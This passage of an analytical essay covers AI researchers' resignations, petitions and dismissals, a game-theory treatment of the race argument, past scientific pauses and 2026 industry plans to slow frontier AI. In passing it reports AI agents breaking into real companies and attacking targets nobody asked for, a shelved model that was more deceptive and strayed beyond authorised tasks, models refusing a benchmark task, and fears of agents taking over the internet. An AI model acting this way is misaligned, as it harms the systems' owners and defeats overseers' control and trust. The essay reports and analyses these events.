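The delays in the table are judgments, and someone who knows the history better could reasonably change any of them, but "a week or two" fits only the first row. The excuse is weakest for the decades when a hundred people worked on neural networks, because Hinton mattered a great deal then. He also needed an excuse least in those decades, since he had little reason to think the work dangerous. By his later years at Google he had more reason to worry, but thousands of others were doing similar work.

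### Scarce researchers

Hinton estimates that hundreds of thousands of clever people now work on AI, so most of them should be easier to replace than he was. The best researchers, however, are in "extraordinarily short supply", Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Bidding for them in 2025 drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and gave them enormous leverage over their employers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers.

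High pay is weaker evidence than it seems that a researcher is hard to replace. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research, a person who makes that spending 1 per cent more productive is worth $100 million a year to it. Another candidate who would make it 0.9 per cent more productive would do nearly as well. Even small differences in ability can therefore lead to large differences in pay.

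The factual premise is least true of the researchers whose work matters most, because companies fill their most important posts from one another, as in the middle rows of the table of replacements. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to OpenAI in July 2026. It also lost John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Meta spent heavily on recruits and then saw several of them leave, some for OpenAI. If a researcher of this rank gave up capability research altogether, the field would lose most of what she contributes, even if her employer hired a famous successor within a week.

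### AI as the replacement

Companies may soon be able to fill a researcher's job without hiring anyone. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments, a skill people associate with experienced researchers. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate coding model did the programming. They also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, with the same coding model and the same limit of 40 hours' use of one powerful chip.

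Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt at each problem, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, still takes over 14 months to double.

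The problems were tidier than real research. Each came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The test also left out choosing which problems are worth working on. The best human experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from a lucky run, because they first measured how much results varied by chance. The researchers found no component that was new to the literature in the models' 540 submissions or in the experts' submissions.

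Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a company can replace any departing researcher at once with a system that does 95 per cent of her work. The company then loses half a day from one resignation instead of 2.8. If 100 researchers leave, it loses 50 days instead of 680, because it can run as many copies of the system as its chips allow. Automation would therefore weaken joint refusals even more than individual ones. The 100 researchers had power because only 40 people could replace them, and copies of the system would remove that limit.

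Before that happens, some researchers may become harder to replace. If AI systems do nearly everything except choose the problems, a person who chooses well directs far more work than she could before, and losing her sets the work back further. AI systems can also refuse. Two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the result as missing data. But a company can retrain a model that refuses or use a different one, which is easier than changing the mind of a scientist who has other job offers.

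Todd, who wrote the thesis on chains of replacements, argued in a May 2026 interview that AI research could be automated within a few years and that this changes what people should do with their careers (Qureshi, 2026). If Todd is right, refusing now is worth more than refusing later. This matters most to employees who share Hinton's fears but plan to stay for now and quit if their company does something reckless, because they are assuming the company will still need them then.

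## What resignations and protests have changed

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), spent part of the Second World War working out how to predict an aircraft's path so that gunners could aim ahead of it. When a researcher on a guided-missile project later asked for his report on this work, Wiener refused. The Atlantic Monthly printed his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". In it, he wrote that he did not expect to publish anything more that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". His refusal did little to hinder missile designers, because the report belonged to the government and, as Wiener said in the letter, the researcher was free to request it there. It came out as a book two years later. Wiener kept his later work away from military projects, and he started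 a public argument about scientists' responsibilities in which Albert Einstein took his side.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, went to Los Alamos in early 1944 to help build the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left late that year, after learning that the Germans had given up, and is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience. The bomb was ready seven months later, so his absence can't have delayed it much. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he did not persuade them either. He had far more influence afterwards. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War that helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace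 Prize with the organisation. But Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who had stayed at Los Alamos until the bomb was finished, also attended the first Pugwash meeting, so a scientist did not have to leave the project to campaign later.

### Leike, Kokotajlo and the "right to warn"

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sutskever seemed to suggest he was not leaving over safety, according to Fortune (2024).

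OpenAI broke up the team within days. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in a public note, saying that it isn't easy to make a new technology safe for the first time (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). On 28 May the company announced a new board committee on safety and said in the same statement that it had begun training its next frontier model. Leike, a safety researcher, joined Anthropic that day to continue his research, so his move took nobody from OpenAI's capability teams.

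Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI on how companies and governments should manage advanced AI, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they already owned unless they signed a promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused. The news site Vox published the terms in May, and within about a week OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from them. Kokotajlo kept his shares, according to Huxiu.

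Kokotajlo's resignation changed what a frontier company did more clearly than any other resignation has, though Vox and the people who gave it the documents deserve some of the credit. He had objected to a specific clause that a journalist could print, few people would defend, and OpenAI could drop without giving up any research.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). Kokotajlo signed it, and Hinton and Bengio endorsed it. The signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies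 to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after this failed.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the letter's signatories was legal. California's AI transparency law of September 2025 now protects some employees of frontier companies who report catastrophic risks. That is close to what the signatories wanted, but other groups also campaigned for the law, and it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

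Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AI safety had left by August 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". If the people who left were the most worried, their departure made OpenAI's remaining staff less likely to object to its plans.

### The resignations of February 2026

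Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". He was referring to AI and several other crises, and he said he might study poetry. Two days later Zoë Hitzig explained in The New York Times that she had left OpenAI over its advertising plans. CNN Business' *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) included them in a wave of departing researchers and executives who were publicly warning of danger.

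In the same week, news emerged that OpenAI had disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team, set up in 2024 to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose of benefiting humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said the research was "wrapping up" and became the company's "chief futurist" (Tech Brew, 2026).

The resignations made headlines but had little visible effect on either company. OpenAI went ahead with advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally later that month, after Sharma, the head of one of its safety teams, had resigned. He would have been hard to satisfy because he did not ask Anthropic to reverse any particular decision.

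### The petition of July 2026

Employees who stayed published *Pacing the Frontier* together in July 2026. A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some presumably thought signing carried a risk.

Their employers had less to fear from the petition than its length suggests. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development. As Zvi points out, the signatories asked only for preparations, so an executive could agree with all of it without changing any plans for the year.

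Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, suggests that the petition had a more direct effect. By her account, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to it, while they investigated how their models had broken into real systems. PBS reports only that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations until they had better monitoring and safeguards. The break-ins would have been reason enough for either pause, even without the petition. Any pause in training at OpenAI was also short or partial, because on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released.

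### Jacob Coxon

Unlike Leike and Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon had worked on making models more capable. His field was pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. He began this work at OpenAI in 2023 and had been doing it at Anthropic for four months when he resigned on 8 September 2026. The Next Web reported that he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

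*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation post. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", its internal chat system.

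He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. This was a prediction based on four months at Anthropic, and it was reasonable, since the company had already dropped a promise that it thought would put it at a disadvantage.

Within a day the post had more than 115 million views. Views count how often a post appears on people's screens, but very few statements about AI safety have come near that number. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan said it was past time for Congress to act. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, notes that Trahan had recently introduced her own bill. Sanders was probably already working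 on his. Both politicians could use the resignation to draw attention to laws they already wanted.

Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. One of them, Evan Hubinger, also said he believed the company was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that studies how to oversee AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align them. These endorsements made it harder for sceptics to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who had not been there long enough to know.

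### OpenAI's changes of policy and its dismissals

Curi writes that by the autumn of 2026 researchers were a political force inside the companies. After some of OpenAI's researchers openly criticised a political group that opposed much AI regulation, Brockman abandoned a plan to give the group another $25 million. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards cooperating with it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. One person close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company.

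OpenAI gave a different explanation, with a spokesperson saying the company welcomed internal debate but based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that was advancing. Curi also heard from people close to the companies that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to the attention safety incidents had attracted. Once executives expected some regulation whatever they did, they had a commercial reason to help write it. The researchers probably deserve more credit for the cancelled donation, which they had criticised by name, than for the new position on regulation, which suited the company's interests anyway.

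On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They responded with a public letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI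 had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

OpenAI denied this on 9 October. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It did not say what the breach was. The three also said they were not the source of a press report about security concerns over Astra, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*.

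Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts until OpenAI gives details. Both could be partly true, since a company can have a sensible rule on confidential information and enforce it more strictly against its critics. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the superalignment team over an alleged leak. By his account, which Mowshowitz reviews in *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and had earlier angered the company by sending its board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied firing him over those concerns.

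The dismissals may discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Safety researchers sometimes have to discuss unreleased models with outside evaluators, and they can easily break confidentiality rules in doing so. If they don't know what their colleagues did wrong, the cautious choice is to tell evaluators less. The signatories of the "right to warn" letter wanted to protect people in this position, but two years later OpenAI's staff still could not be sure what they were allowed to disclose.

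### What eight former employees told New York Magazine

New York Magazine interviewed eight people in October 2026. Most had known about the dangers of AI when they joined their companies, and some had joined because of those dangers. According to Huxiu, they had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

Coxon said that pretraining at first felt much like any other mathematical research. He became frightened when he saw what the company expected of its next models. He decided to leave after talking to Anthropic's head of research about plans for the coming year, because some of the people involved no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time. He had assumed that all of society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

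Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on superalignment, then joined Anthropic and later left it too. He thought the two companies justified themselves in opposite ways. OpenAI talked up the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks. Anthropic stressed the risks but needed to see its competitors as villains to justify having to stay ahead of them. Both went on to build stronger models. Kokotajlo called this sort of reasoning a "moral debt". A company gains power by doing something it admits is dangerous and promises to use that power for good later, but it can always find a reason to delay while it has competitors.

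Kokotajlo had tried to change OpenAI from inside. He said its leaders were very good at listening to everyone and agreeing with them, and then did nothing. David Robinson described a different obstacle when he left OpenAI that autumn, after three and a half years there and work on safety reports for twelve releases of frontier models. He wrote in The Atlantic that he and his colleagues were so busy hurrying from one release to the next that they had little time to consider any fundamental change. He thought AI companies should operate more like well-run nuclear power stations, where one person's mistake does not cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

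The interviewees were much less sure what leaving would achieve. Coxon planned to stop taking part, resign and probably tell everyone, but he had no idea what came after that. He said staying at a company can be a way to cope with helplessness, because people feel a little safer when they can watch the next model being trained. One researcher told Kokotajlo that he was nobody now and asked who would protect him.

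Some have found useful work after leaving AI companies. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, started AVERI, an organisation for independent audits of AI companies, because he did not want the companies to assess themselves. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research, was more concerned about people losing their jobs than about extinction, and wanted to make the transition gentler for them. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape control. Like Rotblat, they all depend on other people to act, but they no longer need an employer's permission to publish.

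### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan

Amodei called for a slowdown three days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected the timing, but the dates alone are weak evidence that it prompted his call. Amodei's plan was detailed, so he had probably been working on it for more than three days.

Many other things were pushing him in that direction. AI agents had broken into real companies during the summer. More than 500 of his own employees had signed the petition in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned against scaling at full speed two days before Coxon's post. Hours before the post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Coxon himself thought that the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement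 between American companies more likely.

The simplest explanation is that Coxon, Clark, Pachocki and Amodei were all reacting to the same events. If so, Amodei might have published much the same plan even if Coxon had stayed in his job. Coxon could still have made a difference by making silence more embarrassing, particularly for a company about to sell shares to the public. To find out whether Coxon influenced the plan, one would need to know when Amodei began writing it and whether he changed anything after 8 September.

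Sharma, one of those who resigned in February, had far less effect on public debate than Coxon, although he had led a safety team, which should have made him at least as credible. Coxon wrote a plainer warning, named two companies and had senior colleagues to back him up. But he also spoke after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real companies, and that may explain most of the difference.

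### Leaving compared with staying

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain, and that each choice affects the other. Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But the people who care most may leave first, and then nobody is left to complain.

Both halves of his argument apply to AI companies. OpenAI's researchers could influence its position on regulation because they were hard to replace, and every resignation reminded executives of that. But OpenAI had lost many of its most worried employees in 2024. If they had stayed, more of its staff might have signed the July petition, or the petition might have demanded more.

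People who stayed seem to have had more effect on company policy than those who left, who attracted more public attention. The main exception is Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. The two groups also needed each other in September 2026, because Coxon could speak without worrying about his job and Hubinger could confirm that people still at the company agreed. Hubinger posted his warning in reply to Coxon, though it would have been news on its own.

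Most of what the employees won was easy for the companies to grant. OpenAI gave up little by changing a severance agreement, cancelling a donation or supporting a state bill. Employees have occasionally won concessions that were harder to grant. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google withdrew its promise in 2025.

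When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. It was the most powerful threat to resign in the industry's history, but it had nothing to do with slowing AI down. Many of the employees stood to lose money because his dismissal endangered a sale of their shares, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees who threatened to leave over safety would be putting their money at risk, and they could hardly do the same work for a rival.

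No departure is known to have delayed a model. Companies rarely publish their internal schedules, so outsiders would not notice a delay as small as the 2.8 days lost in the earlier worked example. The known interruptions have other explanations. OpenAI's interruption followed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's pause on releases began nearly three months after Coxon left, and Amodei gave a different reason for it.

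## Can a whole field stop?

No single resignation is known to have delayed an AI model, but companies or governments might slow AI down if enough of them acted together. Hinton has long doubted that they would, because China and rival companies would carry on. According to this "race argument", stopping is futile or harmful because competitors would continue. The argument is sound in some situations but not others, and a small game-theory model helps to tell them apart.

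### The race argument as a game

Suppose two rivals, such as the United States and China, must each decide whether to stop developing more powerful AI or to race. In this example, with invented values, each side gets 4 if both stop and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 1. Racing by either side also risks a disaster that would take 10 from each. A 10 per cent chance of disaster therefore lowers each side's expected value by 1 whenever either races, and a 30 per cent chance lowers it by 3.

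| One side | Its rival | Its payoff if the chance of disaster is 10% | Its payoff if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Stops | 5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0 |
| Stops | Races | 0 | −2 |

At 10 per cent, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival stops, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

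At 30 per cent the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each side now prefers to stop if its rival stops, and to race if its rival races. It should stop if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

With these values, the change comes at 20 per cent, the top of Hinton's usual range, though other values would move it. Both sides have to be worried. If China's leaders put the chance at 30 per cent and America's put it at 10 per cent, the Americans would race, and the Chinese would expect this and race too.

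Verification can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without making anyone more afraid of AI. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough, the other side can start racing again. At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the cheat then gets 2 instead of 5. The game becomes a stag hunt if the chance of being caught this way is more than one in three, because cheating is then worth less than 4 on average. Inspection also protects the side that keeps its word. If inspectors catch four cheats in five, a side should stop as long as it thinks its rival is more than about 22 per cent likely to stop.

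The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles did include inspections. For 13 years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Soviet government had resisted such inspections for decades, so Hinton's belief that no country would open its servers to foreigners may be too pessimistic.

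### Katja Grace's reply to fatalism

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote for people who already feared that somebody would build a machine that destroys humanity. They could try to build a safe one first, or try to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. She found it odd that her colleagues thought it was hard but worth trying to design a safe superintelligence before any careless competitor built a dangerous one, yet dismissed persuading companies and governments to wait as too hard to try.

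She listed valuable technologies that people have held back. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines for about 30 years, although the bacteria kill roughly half a million people a year. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might give them an advantage over rivals and no worldwide treaty forbids it.

Grace (2023) also doubts that "race" is the right word. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, she points out that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI may win this one. In the model above, this amounts to a high chance of disaster, so her argument will persuade only people who already take that chance seriously. Yann LeCun does not, so he could accept her reasoning and still go on building AI.

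Her examples refute the claim that nobody can ever stop a useful technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because none of those technologies had the backing of several of the world's richest companies. Karpf (2026) reaches a similar view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks new technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money, but that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what makes money.

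### Three times scientists held back

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a splitting uranium atom released spare neutrons, they might set off a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep their neutron measurements from German physicists. Fermi agreed reluctantly. Joliot-Curie's team published in March, and Szilard and Fermi then published too. By the end of the year physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission.

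Szilard did better in 1940, when Europe was at war. He and Fermi had found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and he persuaded Fermi to withhold the result. American journals soon began sending papers on fission to a committee that decided whether to delay them. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, judged it unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed their work. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing research on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

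Szilard was trying to win a race and never stopped his own research, but biologists did stop some of theirs in 1974. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and that July Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Berg later said everyone had complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents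 did not happen.

The US government imposed the gain-of-function pause after a series of accidents with anthrax and bird flu in its laboratories in 2014. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals. The pause initially applied to 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue. It did not cover work funded by other countries or private donors.

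| Precedent | What stopped | For how long | Why | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's first attempt, 1939 | Publication of some neutron measurements | About six weeks | Fear of a German bomb | A French team published |
| American secrecy on fission, from 1940 | Publication, while research sped up | Until 1945 | The same fear | The United States had used the bomb |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | Fear of dangerous new microbes | Scientists agreed on precautions |
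| Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | New US funding for work on three kinds of virus | About three years | Laboratory accidents and fear of a pandemic | Officials began reviewing projects one by one |

No whole field stopped in any of these cases. The biologists gave up a small part of their work for a few months and expected to resume most of it. They also had few commercial reasons to refuse, since Genentech, the first big company to use their methods, did not exist until 1976. AI companies, by contrast, have a great deal to lose. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

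In other respects AI should be easier to stop. A biologist could do one of the forbidden experiments in an ordinary laboratory, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips in a building that is hard to hide. From outside, though, a data centre training a model looks much like one running a model for customers.

There are also fewer organisations to persuade, since perhaps ten companies can train a model near the frontier. But even ten is a lot if one defector is enough to restart the race. If each company were 95 per cent likely to keep an agreement, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten kept it would be about 60 per cent.

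### The 2023 letter and a shelved model

The signatories of the March 2023 letter asked companies to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No frontier company announced a pause and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training a new model called Gemini. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own frontier company, xAI.

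Yet nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in those six months, so someone who watched only the companies' products might have thought they were complying. Anyone checking a pause would therefore have to look at training as well as releases.

Dario Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but engineers and diplomats could have used the six months to work on inspection methods, which governments now badly need and which do not depend on how capable the models are.

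Companies sometimes hold back a single model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks its users had authorised.

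OpenAI made this decision without any promise from its competitors, so competition does not always force a company to release whatever it has. But this was easier than a general halt would be, because customers don't want a model that deceives them. OpenAI also kept working and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Amodei's plan and what has come of it

In his essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could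 greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps: outside evaluators in each frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) shows that Altman committed only to this proposal, which is the least demanding. The second step is harder, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing on how much to produce.

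The first step has gone furthest. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

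METR carried out an early test of outside evaluation, with mixed results, when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible worry, and any inspection scheme will have to deal with it. The evaluators did see the evidence, so a government that trusted such inspectors could rely on them, but a rival government probably would not trust inspectors whose findings it could not check.

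On the second step, companies have begun to discuss what they would limit. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November that they limit pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until its methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures. He welcomed the idea but thought loss had several drawbacks. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could presumably stay within its limit and still make a much more capable model.

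Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Outsiders would learn more from these figures than from a list of releases, but only if somebody independent checks them. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that many people now support "pacing" but nobody has worked out what it means or how to enforce it.

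Little has come of the third step. During a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. It may prevent a misunderstanding, but neither country can use it to check what the other is training.

### Fourteen days

When Amodei announced the pause on releases on 30 November, he also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff, including some of the company's most senior capability researchers, are moving to safety and security. Those researchers are withdrawing from capability research, though their employer arranged the move.

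Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, interprets the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race.

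Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if a self-improving AI is six generations away from being unstoppable, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

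By the same arithmetic, the period Amodei recommends for everyone would add 360 to 540 days, about the lower half of the "year or two" he hopes to gain. Even this estimate is generous, because a company could keep making progress with its older models while it waited. So his legal proposal roughly matches what he says is needed, but Anthropic's voluntary effort falls far short.

Amodei defends six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This repeats the race argument, which Häggström rejects. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. His side's slogan is "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument.

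In the model above, stopping alone is a mistake because a disaster is just as likely with one racer as with two. If the second racer raised the chance of disaster by more than 20 percentage points, it would do better to stop even if its rival carried on. Amodei believes Anthropic has the opposite effect and makes the industry safer by setting an example. The model also leaves out the effect of "raising awareness". If a leading company shut down its research and said why, it might change what governments believe about the danger, and so change the incentives for everyone else. Nobody knows how likely that is, because no frontier company has tried it.

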